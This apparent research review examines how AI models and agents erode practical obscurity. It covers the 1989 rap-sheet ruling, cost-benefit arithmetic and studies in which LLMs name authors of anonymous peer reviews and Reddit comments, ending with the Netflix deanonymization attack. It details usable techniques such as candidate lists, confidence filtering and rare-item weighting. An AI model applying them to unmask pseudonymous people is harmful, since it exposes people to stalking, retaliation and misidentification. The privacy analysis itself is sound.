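# Forecasting the erosion of practical obscurity by general-purpose multimodal AI models

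## Practical obscurity and what it means to identify someone

Practical obscurity is the protection people have when information about them is open to anyone in principle but takes too much effort to find or connect. For example, any visitor to a county courthouse may read a conviction record kept there, but hardly anyone makes the trip, and nobody searches every courthouse in the country to check whether a new neighbour has a record. Much of ordinary life has the same protection. Someone who complains about an employer on a forum under an invented username, or who walks through the background of a stranger's holiday photo, usually stays unidentified because nobody has a reason to spend a day finding out who they are.

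For a long time, the machines that could help with such a search were specialised tools, each built for one identification task, such as matching faces or comparing voices. Developers train general-purpose AI models for many tasks at once, and the multimodal ones take images, audio or video as well as text. Nobody built these models to identify people, but they can read a thousand forum posts, study a street sign in a photo and run web searches, and anyone with a subscription can use them. How close they come to the performance of specialised tools depends on the clue (writing, personal details, photo backgrounds, faces, gait, voices) and on what one means by identifying someone, which covers several different tasks.

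### The 1989 decision

The term "practical obscurity" comes from a dispute over one man's criminal record. A CBS news correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a legal-defence group for journalists, asked the FBI for the records of four members of the Medico family. They made the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which opens federal agency records to the public. The Pennsylvania Crime Commission had described the family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organised crime figures, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt Congressman. The requesters sued in 1979, according to the Reporters Committee's own history of the case. The FBI released the files of three of the Medicos after they died but refused to release the file of the fourth, Charles.

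The journalists wanted his "rap sheet", a summary of arrests, charges, convictions and time in prison. The FBI kept such summaries on more than 24 million people. The request covered only matters already on the public record, and the appeals court thought a person's privacy interest in such matters was minimal at best. The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 22 March 1989. In *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989), the U.S. Department of Justice welcomed the ruling as a strikingly broad victory for the Government.

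Justice John Paul Stevens based his opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, on the "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses, archives and police stations across the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". He argued that the items in the summary could not have been freely available beforehand, because the government had spent money collecting and indexing them and because nobody would have needed the statute to get freely available records. He also noted that 47 states restricted access to criminal-history summaries even though the individual events in them were public. The phrase "practical obscurity" came from the Government. Stevens first quoted it and then adopted it in the holding, where he wrote that the privacy interest in keeping rap sheets practically obscure "will always be high".

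The ruling is narrower than its fame suggests. The Court was interpreting one exemption in one statute, and in a footnote it distinguished that question from privacy under tort law and the Constitution. All nine justices agreed on the result, but Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Brennan, rejected a rule covering every rap sheet and asked what would happen if a sheet showed a congressional candidate's five-year-old conviction for tax fraud. The legal scholar Jane Kirtley later objected that moving data from paper to electronic form should not change its public nature. Her objection is fair for any single record but weaker against Stevens's claim, which concerned the labour of compiling many records and what happens to a person once someone else has done it.

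The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry for *practical obscurity* lists travel to see the record, the passage of time and the limits of indexing as barriers. These are ordinary obstacles that don't stop a determined searcher.

### Obscurity, secrecy, anonymity and pseudonymity

Online records can be read without travelling to where they are kept, and some commentators concluded that practical obscurity had disappeared. Hartzog and Stutzman (2013) argued in *The Case for Online Obscurity* that it had instead changed form. They define information as obscure online if it lacks one or more of four things that people need to discover or understand it: search visibility, unprotected access, identification and clarity. They treat obscurity as a continuum. A blog that only invited readers can open and no search engine indexes is near the obscure end. A public Twitter account with a first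 name and a blurry photo is much nearer the other end, though most readers still could not tell whose it is or follow every remark. Clarity can depend on the reader, as when teenagers write posts that their friends read one way and their parents another.

AI affects some of the four factors more than others. A model that reads widely may supply missing identification or clarity by working out who wrote a post or what an in-joke means, but this ability does not help it get past a password.

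Secrecy is meant to keep information from outsiders however much time or money they spend, whereas obscure information is available to anyone who spends enough. Anonymity concerns the link between content and a person, so a leaflet with no name on it is anonymous even if a million people read it. Hartzog and Stutzman warn against treating every lack of a name as anonymity, since people recognise the neighbour who walks her dog at the same hour each day without knowing her name. Pseudonymity replaces a real name with a lasting substitute, so a reader can follow everything "bluefinch77" has written without knowing who that is.

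These protections overlap in practice. A pseudonym rests on secrecy if its holder never reveals a detail that also appears under their real name. Most people are less careful and mention a job, a town, a dog or a conference, details that somebody could use to trace them. Their pseudonyms rest on practical obscurity alone, so the protection can fail without anyone breaking into anything. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) concludes that it no longer holds.

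### Cost against value

Hartzog and Selinger (2013) observed in *Big Data in Small Hands* that the obstacles keeping everyday disclosures within a small circle range from effort to money. In *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity*, Hartzog and Selinger (2015) argued that when information is hard to get or interpret, only people who find the effort or expense acceptable will do the detective work. Who will do it is a matter of probability, and no amount of difficulty will deter everyone.

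Ford (2016), in *Unilateral Invasions of Privacy*, turned this into a decision rule. Many intrusions need no cooperation from the person concerned, who may never hear of them. Such an intrusion goes ahead when the outsider's private benefit exceeds the outsider's private cost, whatever it does to the subject or to society. Ford adds that real people judge both sides under uncertainty, so the rule predicts likelihoods. If an attempt may fail, one can write the condition as

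qV > C

where q is the chance that the attempt succeeds, V is what success is worth to the searcher and C is what the attempt costs.

Suppose a private investigator charges $400 to look for the owner of a forum account and succeeds one time in four. The search is worthwhile only if the name is worth more than $1,600. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 per profile to run an AI agent (a model that plans and carries out its own web searches). At the same success rate, the agent's search breaks even if the name is worth $4 to $16. The investigator's fee and the success rate are invented, but the gap is so wide that other plausible figures would lead to much the same conclusion. The gap matters most for bulk searches. Ten thousand accounts would cost $4 million with the investigator and at most $40,000 with the agent, so it becomes affordable to search for people whom nobody would have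 thought worth pursuing individually.

A model can therefore erode practical obscurity without identifying people better than existing methods do. Lermen and colleagues report that the models they tested pick up signals a skilled investigator would also recognise, but at a lower price. A model that identified people slightly better than the best specialised tool, but cost a hundred times as much, would do much less damage.

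However, Ford includes social and legal costs in C as well as computing time. In November 2011 the mall operator Forest City began tracking shoppers' phones in two of its malls, using a system already in use in Australia and Britain, and stopped after a day because regulators and others objected. Technology can also raise costs. Encryption does so by design, and Ford noted that computers had made financial crime more expensive to investigate because investigators had to go through hundreds of thousands of files. That last obstacle now seems unlikely to last, since language models can read in bulk cheaply.

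### Five tasks that go by one name

A landlord finds an unsigned, handwritten note in the laundry room of a building with twelve tenants. The note complains about a dryer that runs at five in the morning. The landlord could try to learn several things from it.

| Task | What it asks | In the laundry room |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Do these two samples come from the same person? | Does the note match the handwriting on Ms Adler's lease? |
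| Identification from a list | Which of these candidates is it? | Which of the twelve tenants wrote it? |
| Open-world identification | Who is it, out of everyone? | Who wrote it, given that visitors and neighbours also use the room? |
| Linkage | Do two accounts or records belong to one person, named or not? | Did the same hand write last month's note about the bins? |
| Attribute inference | What is this person like, or where are they? | Does the writer live on the ground floor, next to the dryer? |

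The landlord may be sure that one person wrote both notes and still not know who it was. Working out that the writer lives on the ground floor only narrows the search to four tenants. Picking the lease with the closest handwriting will always produce a name, even if the writer was a tenant's visiting sister. Even a landlord who is good at verification can easily make a false match when searching all the leases. If the landlord wrongly accepts only 5% of pairs written by different people, and the errors are independent, then comparing the note with the leases of the eleven tenants who did not write it has a 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%, probability of producing at least one false match.

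Research on AI models has the same divisions, though headlines tend to merge them. Lermen and colleagues tested three of the tasks. In the first, a web agent received a description of a person and had to find their name on the open internet. In the second, a system had to match a LinkedIn profile to the same person's account in a fixed pool of about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. For the third, linkage, they split the histories of single Reddit users in two and tested whether a system could pair the halves, neither of which carried a name. They describe re-identification as profiling a person, which uses attribute inference, and then matching the profile to an identity, so a model that guesses someone's city and occupation has finished only the profiling.

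Testing on a fixed pool can also overstate a system's ability. In most of the fixed-pool experiments, every person sought was among the candidates, so declining to answer was never the right response, whereas a real searcher can seldom be sure that the person is in the pool.

### Three routes to a name

A general-purpose model can sometimes identify a person from its training alone. Given a photo of a film star or a paragraph by a much-quoted essayist, it may produce the name without looking anything up, because its training data contained many examples with that name attached. The people it can name this way form a candidate pool that nobody can list, and adding someone to it takes more training. The operator of a specialised face matcher, by contrast, can enrol any private citizen from one photo and search for that person a minute later. A claim that a model "matches a specialised tool"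 at this kind of identification can therefore mean only that it names about as many well-known people as the tool does when the tool's gallery contains those same people. The finding is almost irrelevant to people with little presence in the training data.

The model can also compare two samples, such as two essays or two recordings, even if the person never appeared in its training data. This is the clearest way to test whether it matches a specialised tool, because both can be given the same pairs and their errors counted. But a model that is as accurate as the tool on pairs may still be less useful for search. Specialised systems commonly convert each sample once into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar items lie close together, and can then search millions of stored embeddings very fast. A general-purpose model that compares pairs one at a time has to process each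 pair afresh. At an assumed tenth of a cent per pair, searching a million candidates would cost $1,000. Lermen and colleagues avoided this by using embeddings to narrow the 89,000 forum accounts to the 100 most similar. One model then chose from those 100, and a stronger one checked the choice.

Alternatively, the model may search and call on other tools, including specialised ones. The result then depends on the model, the search engine, its index and any databases the model can reach. An agent that sends a photo to a face-search service and reports the name it returns trivially matches that service, because it has used it. It is more informative to compare the agent with a human investigator who has the same services. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their agent does in minutes what could take such a person hours, but they concede that opaque web search makes it hard to separate the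 language model's contribution from the search engine's.

Tests do not always separate comparing accounts from recalling them, because a model that appears to be comparing two accounts may have been trained on both. Lermen and colleagues suspect that Hacker News and Reddit are in most training collections and that LinkedIn profiles are not. They also found that results improved when the models reasoned for longer. This is some evidence, as they argue, that memorisation alone cannot explain the results, but longer reasoning might also help a model retrieve something it had memorised. Although the distinction hardly matters to the person identified, it matters a good deal for a forecast, because an ability that depends on training exposure will not extend to people who left few traces in the training data.

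### Counting the errors

Verification systems give each pair of samples a similarity score, and an operator sets the threshold above which a pair counts as a match. Lowering the threshold accepts more pairs from different people (false acceptances), while raising it rejects more pairs from the same person (false rejections). The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where these two rates are equal. An equal error rate of 5% means that 5 in every 100 different-person pairs are accepted and 5 in every 100 same-person pairs are rejected. The measure is convenient for ranking systems, but an operator searching a large pool would choose a higher threshold to limit false acceptances.

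The usual measures of identification are precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are right. Recall is the share of findable people whom the system correctly matches, and here does not refer to a model's memory of its training data. A system that answers only when it is nearly certain has high precision and low recall, while one that always guesses tends towards the reverse. Researchers therefore often report recall at a given precision, such as the share of people found when 90% of the answers are right.

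Precision is not a fixed property of a system. It depends on how often the person sought is in the pool at all. Lermen and colleagues give the relation, here in simpler letters:

precision = pT / (pT + pM + (1 − p)F)

The share of targets who are in the pool is p. For those people, T is the rate of correct matches and M is the rate of wrong matches; the system declines to answer in the remaining cases. F is the rate at which the system returns any match for people outside the pool, and every such match is wrong. The fraction divides the right answers by all answers.

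Suppose a system with T = 0.5, M = 0.02 and F = 0.01 runs 10,000 searches. If half the targets are in the pool (p = 0.5), it returns 2,500 correct matches, 100 wrong ones for people in the pool and 50 for people outside it. Precision is 2,500 / 2,650, or about 94%. If only one target in a hundred is in the pool (p = 0.01), the same system returns 50 correct matches, 2 wrong ones for people in the pool and 99 for people outside it. Precision falls to 50 / 151, or about 33%, while recall stays at 50%. To raise precision to 90% with T and M unchanged, F would have to fall from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 2,800.

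Whether 33% is good enough depends on the searcher. A court should not act on it, but a stalker or a fraudster might be content with three names of which one is right. The mistake would then harm the other two people.

This makes F the number to look for in any test, but many tests leave it out because everyone being searched for is in the pool. Lermen and colleagues measured it in one setting by adding 5,000 Reddit profiles that had no match among the candidates. They accept that their recall figures may be too high for the real world, since people who link their accounts openly are probably easier to find, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still apply. That is plausible for a cautious system, but it remains an assumption because nobody can check the answers for people who have stayed hidden.

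M and F are rates per search, while verification studies report errors per comparison, and confusing the two leads to serious mistakes. With a false-match rate of 1% per comparison, searching a pool of a million people for one face or voice would produce about 10,000 false matches and at most one correct match. Keeping the chance of any false match in that search down to 1% would require a rate of about 1 in 100 million per comparison, again assuming independent errors, although real errors cluster among relatives and lookalikes.

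Combining weak clues reduces false matches by shrinking the pool of candidates. The background of a photo might place someone in a small town, and a remark about night shifts might leave 500 plausible residents. A comparison with a 1% false-match rate, which produced 10,000 false matches in the full pool, would then produce about five, few enough for a searcher to check by hand in an afternoon.

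## Naming the author of a single text

Authorship attribution is the task of working out who wrote a text. Most systems for it depend on stylometry, the measurement of writing habits such as preferring "though" to "although" or putting a comma before every "and". People make these small choices without thinking about them. Nobody can be identified from a single habit, since millions of people share it, but a few hundred habits together can distinguish two writers fairly well if there is enough text.

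### What specialised systems measure

Function words ("the", "of", "but", "upon") are the classic feature. Writers need them whatever the subject, so their frequencies depend less on topic than those of nouns do. Burrows' Delta, a measure published in 2002, starts from the commonest words in a collection, perhaps 150 of them, and works out how often each writer uses each one. It converts every frequency into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the collection's average, so that "the" does not swamp rarer words. The distance between writers A and B is the average gap between their scores:

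Δ(A, B) = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

where n is the number of words counted and zᵢ(A) is A's score on word i. The best guess for a disputed text is the candidate at the smallest distance from it.

Other systems count short sequences of letters, spaces and punctuation. These counts pick up spellings such as "-our" and "-ise", favourite word endings, and oddities such as a space before a question mark. Newer systems learn their own features. LUAR and STAR, two neural networks described in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026), turn a text into a style embedding. Training moves the embeddings of texts by the same author closer together and those of texts by different authors further apart. LUAR's developers wanted it to capture habits that persist across topics, but its performance still drops substantially when the texts come from very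 different settings.

Naming the author of a text requires comparing its stylometric profile with writing whose author is known, and one sample is seldom enough. *PersonalBench* (2026) reports a test of LUAR on 2,500 pairs of blog posts by the same author and 2,500 pairs by different authors. LUAR reached an AUC of 0.76 with one post per side and 0.96 with five. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen same-author pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-author pair, so 0.5 is guessing.) A short list of candidates also reduces false matches.

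In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models a blog post from 2004 and a list of anonymous author labels, but no writing samples. The best of the three, Gemma, chose correctly 43% of the time among three authors (chance is 33%) and 8% of the time among fifteen (chance is 7%). Weak results were to be expected, since the labels were arbitrary and the models had nothing to compare the post with. Results improved when the models had a writing sample for each author, and a style embedding did better still.

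A real name is a more useful label, because the model may have read thousands of words by the person who bears it.

### One text and no candidates

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave each model a single text, without the samples or the list, and asked it to name the author, give its evidence and state its confidence. The models had no web access or other tools. The researchers removed bylines, biographies and other direct identifiers but kept indirect clues, such as citations of the writer's own work. They tested two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5), Google's Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

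The largest of their six collections holds 15,136 peer reviews by 3,342 people for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). ICML reviewers are anonymous to the people whose papers they review, and neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever become public. Hal Daumé III, a co-author of the paper who had co-chaired the conference programme, ran this part of the study alone with the approval of his university's ethics board. The model providers received only the text of each review.

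| Collection | Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Argon | Sol | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Private reviews by six volunteers | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Signed reviews from 47 journals | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |
| New papers on language processing | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
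| Short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

The table gives the share of texts for which each model named the right person. Scoring for the ICML reviews allowed abbreviated first names and missing middle names. Requiring an exact match lowers Fable 5.2's score from 55.5% to 50.2%. For papers, naming any co-author counted as correct, which makes them easier. The models ran at their providers' default settings, so Fable 5.2 reasoned at high effort and Opus 5.5 at medium, which may explain some of the gap between them.

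ICML publishes a list of its reviewers, which someone could use to help unmask the author of a review. Desai and colleagues added the list's 3,672 names to the prompt for a sample of 2,000 reviews and told Fable 5.2 to choose from them. Accuracy rose from 55.4% to 76.1%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so for their reviews the model had to choose from names that did not include the right one. This limited its possible accuracy to 84.1%, which means it identified about nine in ten of the reviewers who were on the list. A conventional system would have needed writing samples from all 3,672 people, whereas the model needed only their names.

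The Reddit figure is a share of comments, so the most active users count for more in it. Fable 5.2 named 26% of the 860 users at least once. Every comment had at least 200 words and came from one of 32 forums chosen because long posts were likely there, so the sample is unlike most of what people write on Reddit. A Reddit comment also already displays its author's username, so recovering that username harms someone only if they have posted the text elsewhere or from a disposable account. People may write differently when they do that, and Desai and colleagues did not test disposable accounts.

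The researchers estimate that their experiments on human authorship cost $2,709, excluding some side runs. That is about three cents for each of some 93,000 answers (18,677 texts, five models), though the stronger models presumably cost more than the average. An author with a grudge who pays three cents for a 55% chance of learning a reviewer's name breaks even if the name is worth about five cents to them. If the true price is ten times higher, the name must be worth fifty-odd cents.

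### Whether the models had seen the answers

A model trained on a text with its author's name attached can repeat the name without relying on any feature of the writing. Researchers call this contamination, and it undermines many older attribution tests, which used famous novels or public forum archives.

The ICML reviews are a good answer to the objection that the models had memorised who wrote the texts, since the reviews were never published and no training collection could have paired them with their authors. The same is true of the 398 private reviews, which their writers contributed from 26 conferences and workshops. Only 19 of those had appeared online, all without names. For the four public collections, Desai and colleagues used only texts that appeared after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 came out about ten days after they finished collecting, but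 its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026. The strongest models also did better on the unpublished reviews than on the public Reddit comments and stories, which is the opposite of what memorisation would produce.

The models had seen other writing by the same people. A machine-learning researcher who reviewed for ICML in 2020 has probably published papers, blog posts or code discussions since, and a model trained in 2026 can draw on all of them. The reviewer could not have weighed this risk in 2020 because that later writing did not exist yet.

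### How well the model knows the writer

Outsiders cannot inspect the training data to see how well it covers a given writer, so Desai and colleagues used the model's own familiarity ratings as a substitute. In separate queries, they gave the model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 76% of ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0.

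Opus 5.5's ratings of its own familiarity with people also predict Argon's accuracy, and Argon's ratings predict Opus 5.5's, so the ratings seem to track how much a person has written or how often others mention them. They also predict success better than the obvious alternatives. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's rating separated the accounts it could identify from the rest with an AUC of 0.89, against 0.78 for the number of recent posts. Among the ICML reviewers, citation counts and numbers of papers correlated only weakly with success (0.11 and 0.13). The best outside measure was how often a reviewer's name appeared near that of a machine-learning conference in an open training collection (0.31).

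How much a person has written still matters a great deal. Fable 5.2 identified the author of 2% of comments by users who had not posted in that forum during the previous year, 13% for those with 1 to 50 posts, 54% for those with 201 to 500 and 69% for those with more than 500. Results also varied widely with the forum's subject. The model identified the author of 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but 13% in one where people put questions to anthropologists. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may train on more programming discussion than other kinds. For fiction, they counted ratings on the book site Goodreads, and the model correctly attributed all 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000 ratings and 4% of those by writers without a profile.

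These near-zero results limit how widely the finding applies. The 55.5% figure describes researchers in a field whose members publish constantly under their own names and whose work AI companies have good reason to train on. This method would almost certainly fail to identify someone who has written only a few dozen posts in their life, under a name that appears in no model's training data. An investigator might still identify that person by collecting samples of their writing or searching for personal details they had accidentally revealed.

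More reasoning shifts that limit slightly. Desai and colleagues tested models on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts, varying how long the models reasoned before answering. Fable 5.2 named about 90% of the accounts it rated very familiar at every setting. On the 19 accounts it rated only a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, with most of the gain at the last step. On unfamiliar accounts, accuracy was 8% at the highest setting and zero at all others. The size of the gain on the 19 accounts is uncertain because the group is small, but it suggests that the figures in the table, which come from lower settings, understate how well Fable 5.2 can identify writers who are only a little familiar to it.

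Text length also matters. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, although longer pieces may also come from better-known writers. In the private reviews, it recognised 68% of ordinary reviews but only 31% of meta-reviews, the much shorter summaries in which a senior reviewer weighs the others' opinions. A model may need little text to identify a very familiar writer. The blog post *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked her the most likely author of 125 words from an unpublished essay. Informal tests like hers need caution because account details can reach the model. In an early run by Desai and colleagues, Anthropic's coding program quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that the account holder had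 written, so they switched to a route that carried no account information.

### Style or subject

Self-citation is the obvious clue to who wrote an academic text. Only 106 of the 1,559 signed reviews cited the reviewer's own work. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 80% of those and 17% of the others. At these rates, the 7% of reviews with a self-citation accounted for about a quarter of its correct answers. The ICML reviews may contain self-citations too.

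A model can also name the author of a paper on machine translation by knowing who works on machine translation. To test how often this works, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 either five keywords or the title and abstract from each of 34 new papers that an AI-text detector had labelled as human-written. They asked it to name two researchers, one junior and one senior, who work on the problem, and told it that they were not asking who wrote the paper. The two names included a co-author for 12% of papers when it had the keywords and 53% when it had the title and abstract. When Opus 5.5 had the full text and was asked who wrote it, the figure was 76%.

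For these papers, a well-informed guess from the abstract achieves most of the accuracy of the full text. The remaining 23 percentage points amount to eight papers and should not all be credited to style, because the full text adds methods, datasets and citations as well as prose. The question also differed between the conditions, and the model might have done better with the abstract if it had been trying to name the author.

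In reviews, by contrast, the topic alone rarely identified the writer, because many people are qualified to review any one paper. Opus 5.5 guessed the reviewer 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% of the time from the review itself. A review also shows what its writer cares about, which can be as distinctive as their writing style. Fable 5.2's explanation for one review in *Nature Sustainability* combined both kinds of clue. The reviewer had called themselves "primarily a wellbeing researcher" and had taken a specialist position on whether economic growth makes people happier, which left a handful of candidates. British spelling and slightly non-native phrasing then ruled out most of these.

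Such explanations may not describe what produced the name, but the pattern across thousands of them is suggestive. For the ICML reviews, correct answers tended to come with remarks about technical reasoning and earlier work, while explanations that focused on layout and format tended to come with wrong answers (a correlation of −0.36).

Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, argue that even an abstract reveals something more personal than its topic, the author's characteristic way of framing problems. They gave Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, titles and abstracts published after its training, with five candidate authors for each. It ranked the true author first 42% of the time. Twenty graduate researchers scored 11% on the same task, below the 20% expected from random guessing, so chance is a fairer baseline here than human performance.

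Their own comparison of candidate lists weakens the argument. When the other four candidates came from unrelated fields, the model's shortlist averaged 1.82 names and contained the author 84% of the time. When they came from the source that matched research interests most closely, the shortlist grew to 2.78 names and contained the author 51% of the time. Drawing 2.78 of the five names at random would include the author about 56% of the time, so on these figures the model did no better than chance when the candidates had similar research interests.

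Fiction offers better evidence that models recognise style. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a new *New Yorker* story to Joyce Carol Oates with 93% confidence, citing sentences without subjects, sentences opening with "For", menacing speech without quotation marks, and the theme. Desai and colleagues tested imitation by asking Opus 5.5 to write comments in the manner of Reddit users, given only the username and the forum. The model later attributed at least one of its own imitations to the target for 45% of the users it both rated familiar and could identify from real comments, and for none of the users it neither knew nor could identify. This shows that the model has some stored profile of the familiar users, though a profile may consist of favourite subjects as much as turns of phrase. Having another model rewrite a text to disguise its style lowers accuracy without eliminating it, which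 is consistent with models using both subject matter and style.

For somebody who writes anonymously about a narrow speciality, the mixture is bad news. They can change their punctuation more easily than their expertise.

### When to believe the answer

How much harm a model can do when it is right 31% of the time depends on whether its stated confidence shows which answers are right. On the public texts (ICML reviews excluded), Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. It was badly underconfident, but a searcher could easily correct for that. Someone who acted only on these answers would learn the true author of about 22% of all the texts and would be wrong roughly one time in eight. When the stated confidence was below 25%, the model was right only about 7% of the time. Wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 80% made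 up 0.3% of the total.

Stated confidence predicts accuracy far less well for some other models. At or above the same 25% confidence threshold, Opus 5.5 was right 76% of the time and Argon 53%. DeepSeek gave at least 25% confidence for 72% of texts and named the right author for about 7% of those.

The 87% is the precision of Fable 5.2's confident answers, so it could fall if fewer of the writers were familiar. Confident mistakes made up about 3.4% of all the model's answers. If familiar writers were a tenth as common, and confident correct answers became a tenth as frequent while confident mistakes stayed at the same rate, precision would drop to about 39%. Mistakes might also become rarer, since the model tends to report low confidence for unfamiliar writing, but the 87% would need to be tested before anyone applied it to the general public.

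A searcher who knows nothing about stylometry can also check an answer in a minute by asking the model again. Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on the Reddit comments. It gave the same answer every time for only a third of them, and when its answer changed, it usually went from one wrong name to another. Of the 404 comments with five identical answers, it was right on 310, or 77%.

### Against trained stylometry

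*Frontier models need only one text* finds that general-purpose models are about as good as trained detectors at telling AI-written text from human writing. It includes no trained stylometric system for naming human authors, so evidence on whether general-purpose models match such systems at that task has to come from elsewhere, and most of it concerns older or smaller models.

Some of that evidence favours the general-purpose models. Habib and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which GPT-4 received one writing sample from each candidate, along with advice on which linguistic features to compare. It scored 84% on a measure that combines precision and recall, while conventional and neural methods scored between about 11% and 30%. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reviews another method, which uses the probabilities that Llama 3 assigns to a text and reached about 85%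 accuracy with ten candidates and one sample from each. The paper also describes a tournament for computer code, in which a model compares small groups of programmers and the winners advance. This method picked the right programmer from among hundreds about two-thirds of the time, again with one sample each. Using one sample per author somewhat favours the general-purpose models, because it is close to the worst case for a system that has to learn each writer's habits from examples.

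Results also depend on how the model is used. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, used the probabilities a model assigned to words, rather than its answers to a prompt, to measure how well the style of one text carried over to another. Without any training for the task, this method clearly beat prompting models of similar size at verification. With large enough models, it equalled or beat trained style embeddings in most settings. Prompting alone therefore appears to miss some of what language models have learned about style.

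In *AuthBench* (2026), a large benchmark covering many languages and genres, specialised embedding models were a little better than large generative models at retrieving other texts by the same author, and both were well ahead of word counts. A different family of models did best at verification, so a model's rank on one task can't be used as its rank on the other. In *STEB* (2026), another large benchmark, a version of LUAR scored 78 out of 100 on author retrieval, while jina-embeddings-v3, a general-purpose embedding model, scored 47. Even the trained systems struggled with the hardest verification tests, where LUAR scored 61, compared with 87 on the easy ones. Both benchmarks test models on the embeddings they produce, so neither shows how well Fable 5.2 would do if it could read two texts and think about them.

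The agent in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) combines the two approaches. Given an unsigned news article, it extracts the topic, date and likely publisher, and lists possible authors. It then measures features such as the number of distinct words, sentence length and punctuation in the article and in each candidate's work, and passes the numbers to GPT-4.1, which estimates how likely it is that the same person wrote both.

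The counting helped. With 500 earlier articles by one suspected journalist, the agent reached an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 0.83 at identifying that journalist's work. GPT-4.1 reached 0.68 when it judged style without the numbers, and ordinary text embeddings reached 0.50, about the same as guessing. With ten suspects, the agent's score fell to 0.36.

Open-world identification went much worse. When the agent had to find candidates through web search and its own knowledge, its list of twenty included the true author for 1.2% of articles, and its first choice was never right. When it was given a prebuilt database of journalists and their past work, the list included the author for 78% of articles, but its first choice was right for only 7.8%.

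The two studies differ in too many ways for the gap between that 7.8% and Fable 5.2's 55.5% to show that newer models no longer need stylometry. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, editors smooth out individual habits in news articles, and a model may be less familiar with journalists than with machine-learning researchers. Trained systems can also do well on academic writing. Desai and colleagues mention earlier ones that correctly attributed 73% of papers from their text and references, a higher share than Fable 5.2 achieved on new papers, though those systems chose from limited candidate pools and were tested on different papers.

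A fair comparison would be easy to design. Researchers could collect published papers by the 3,672 people on the ICML list, compute a style embedding for each person, and have LUAR or a similar system match the same 2,000 reviews. The result would be a baseline for Fable 5.2's 76.1%. The trained system would have to match reviews to papers, which are a different kind of writing, but the model faces the same difficulty. Even if the trained system did better, the model would still have an advantage that matters for practical obscurity, because nobody has to spend weeks gathering samples to use it.

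## Linking accounts by what people reveal about themselves

Accounts can be linked through details people disclose about themselves, such as a job, a city, a hobby or an opinion about a film. Someone can change their punctuation and still mention that they are a nurse in Leeds with a rescued greyhound. These details also survive translation into another language, which would destroy most of the habits that stylometry measures. Researchers who study style usually control for the subject of a text, whereas Lermen and colleagues use it as their main signal.

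A few details can identify a person even if none of them is rare. Suppose that in a city of 800,000 people, one in 100 is a nurse and one in 500 keeps a greyhound. If the two facts are unrelated, about 16 people fit both. If a writer who has revealed both also mentions turning forty last week, they are probably the only person who fits all three.

### The Netflix ratings

In October 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with the names removed, for a contest to improve its recommendations. It told customers that they probably couldn't find themselves reliably in the data even if they knew all their own ratings. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that a stranger who knew only a few of a customer's ratings could reliably find that customer's record.

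Their algorithm starts from a few films that the target is known to have rated, with approximate dates, and scores every record in the data against them. Each film that agrees adds to the score with a weight of

w = 1 / log n

where n is the number of subscribers who rated it. Agreement on a film that 50 people rated therefore counts about three times as much as agreement on one that 100,000 people rated. The algorithm then measures how far the best score is ahead of the second best, in standard deviations of all the scores. If the lead is 1.5 or less, it reports no match.

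Eight film ratings were enough to single out 99% of Netflix records, even if two were wrong and the dates were up to two weeks out. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. These figures assume that the searcher already has the ratings and dates. To see whether public sources could supply them, Narayanan and Shmatikov took a few dozen users of the film site IMDb and found two whose public ratings matched a Netflix record, with leads of 28 and 15 standard deviations over the next-best candidate. Nobody could confirm the two matches, but leads that large are very unlikely to arise by chance. In their retrospective, *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* (2019), they traced the work's central idea back at least 60 years. The idea is that several facts can together identify someone even when no single fact does.

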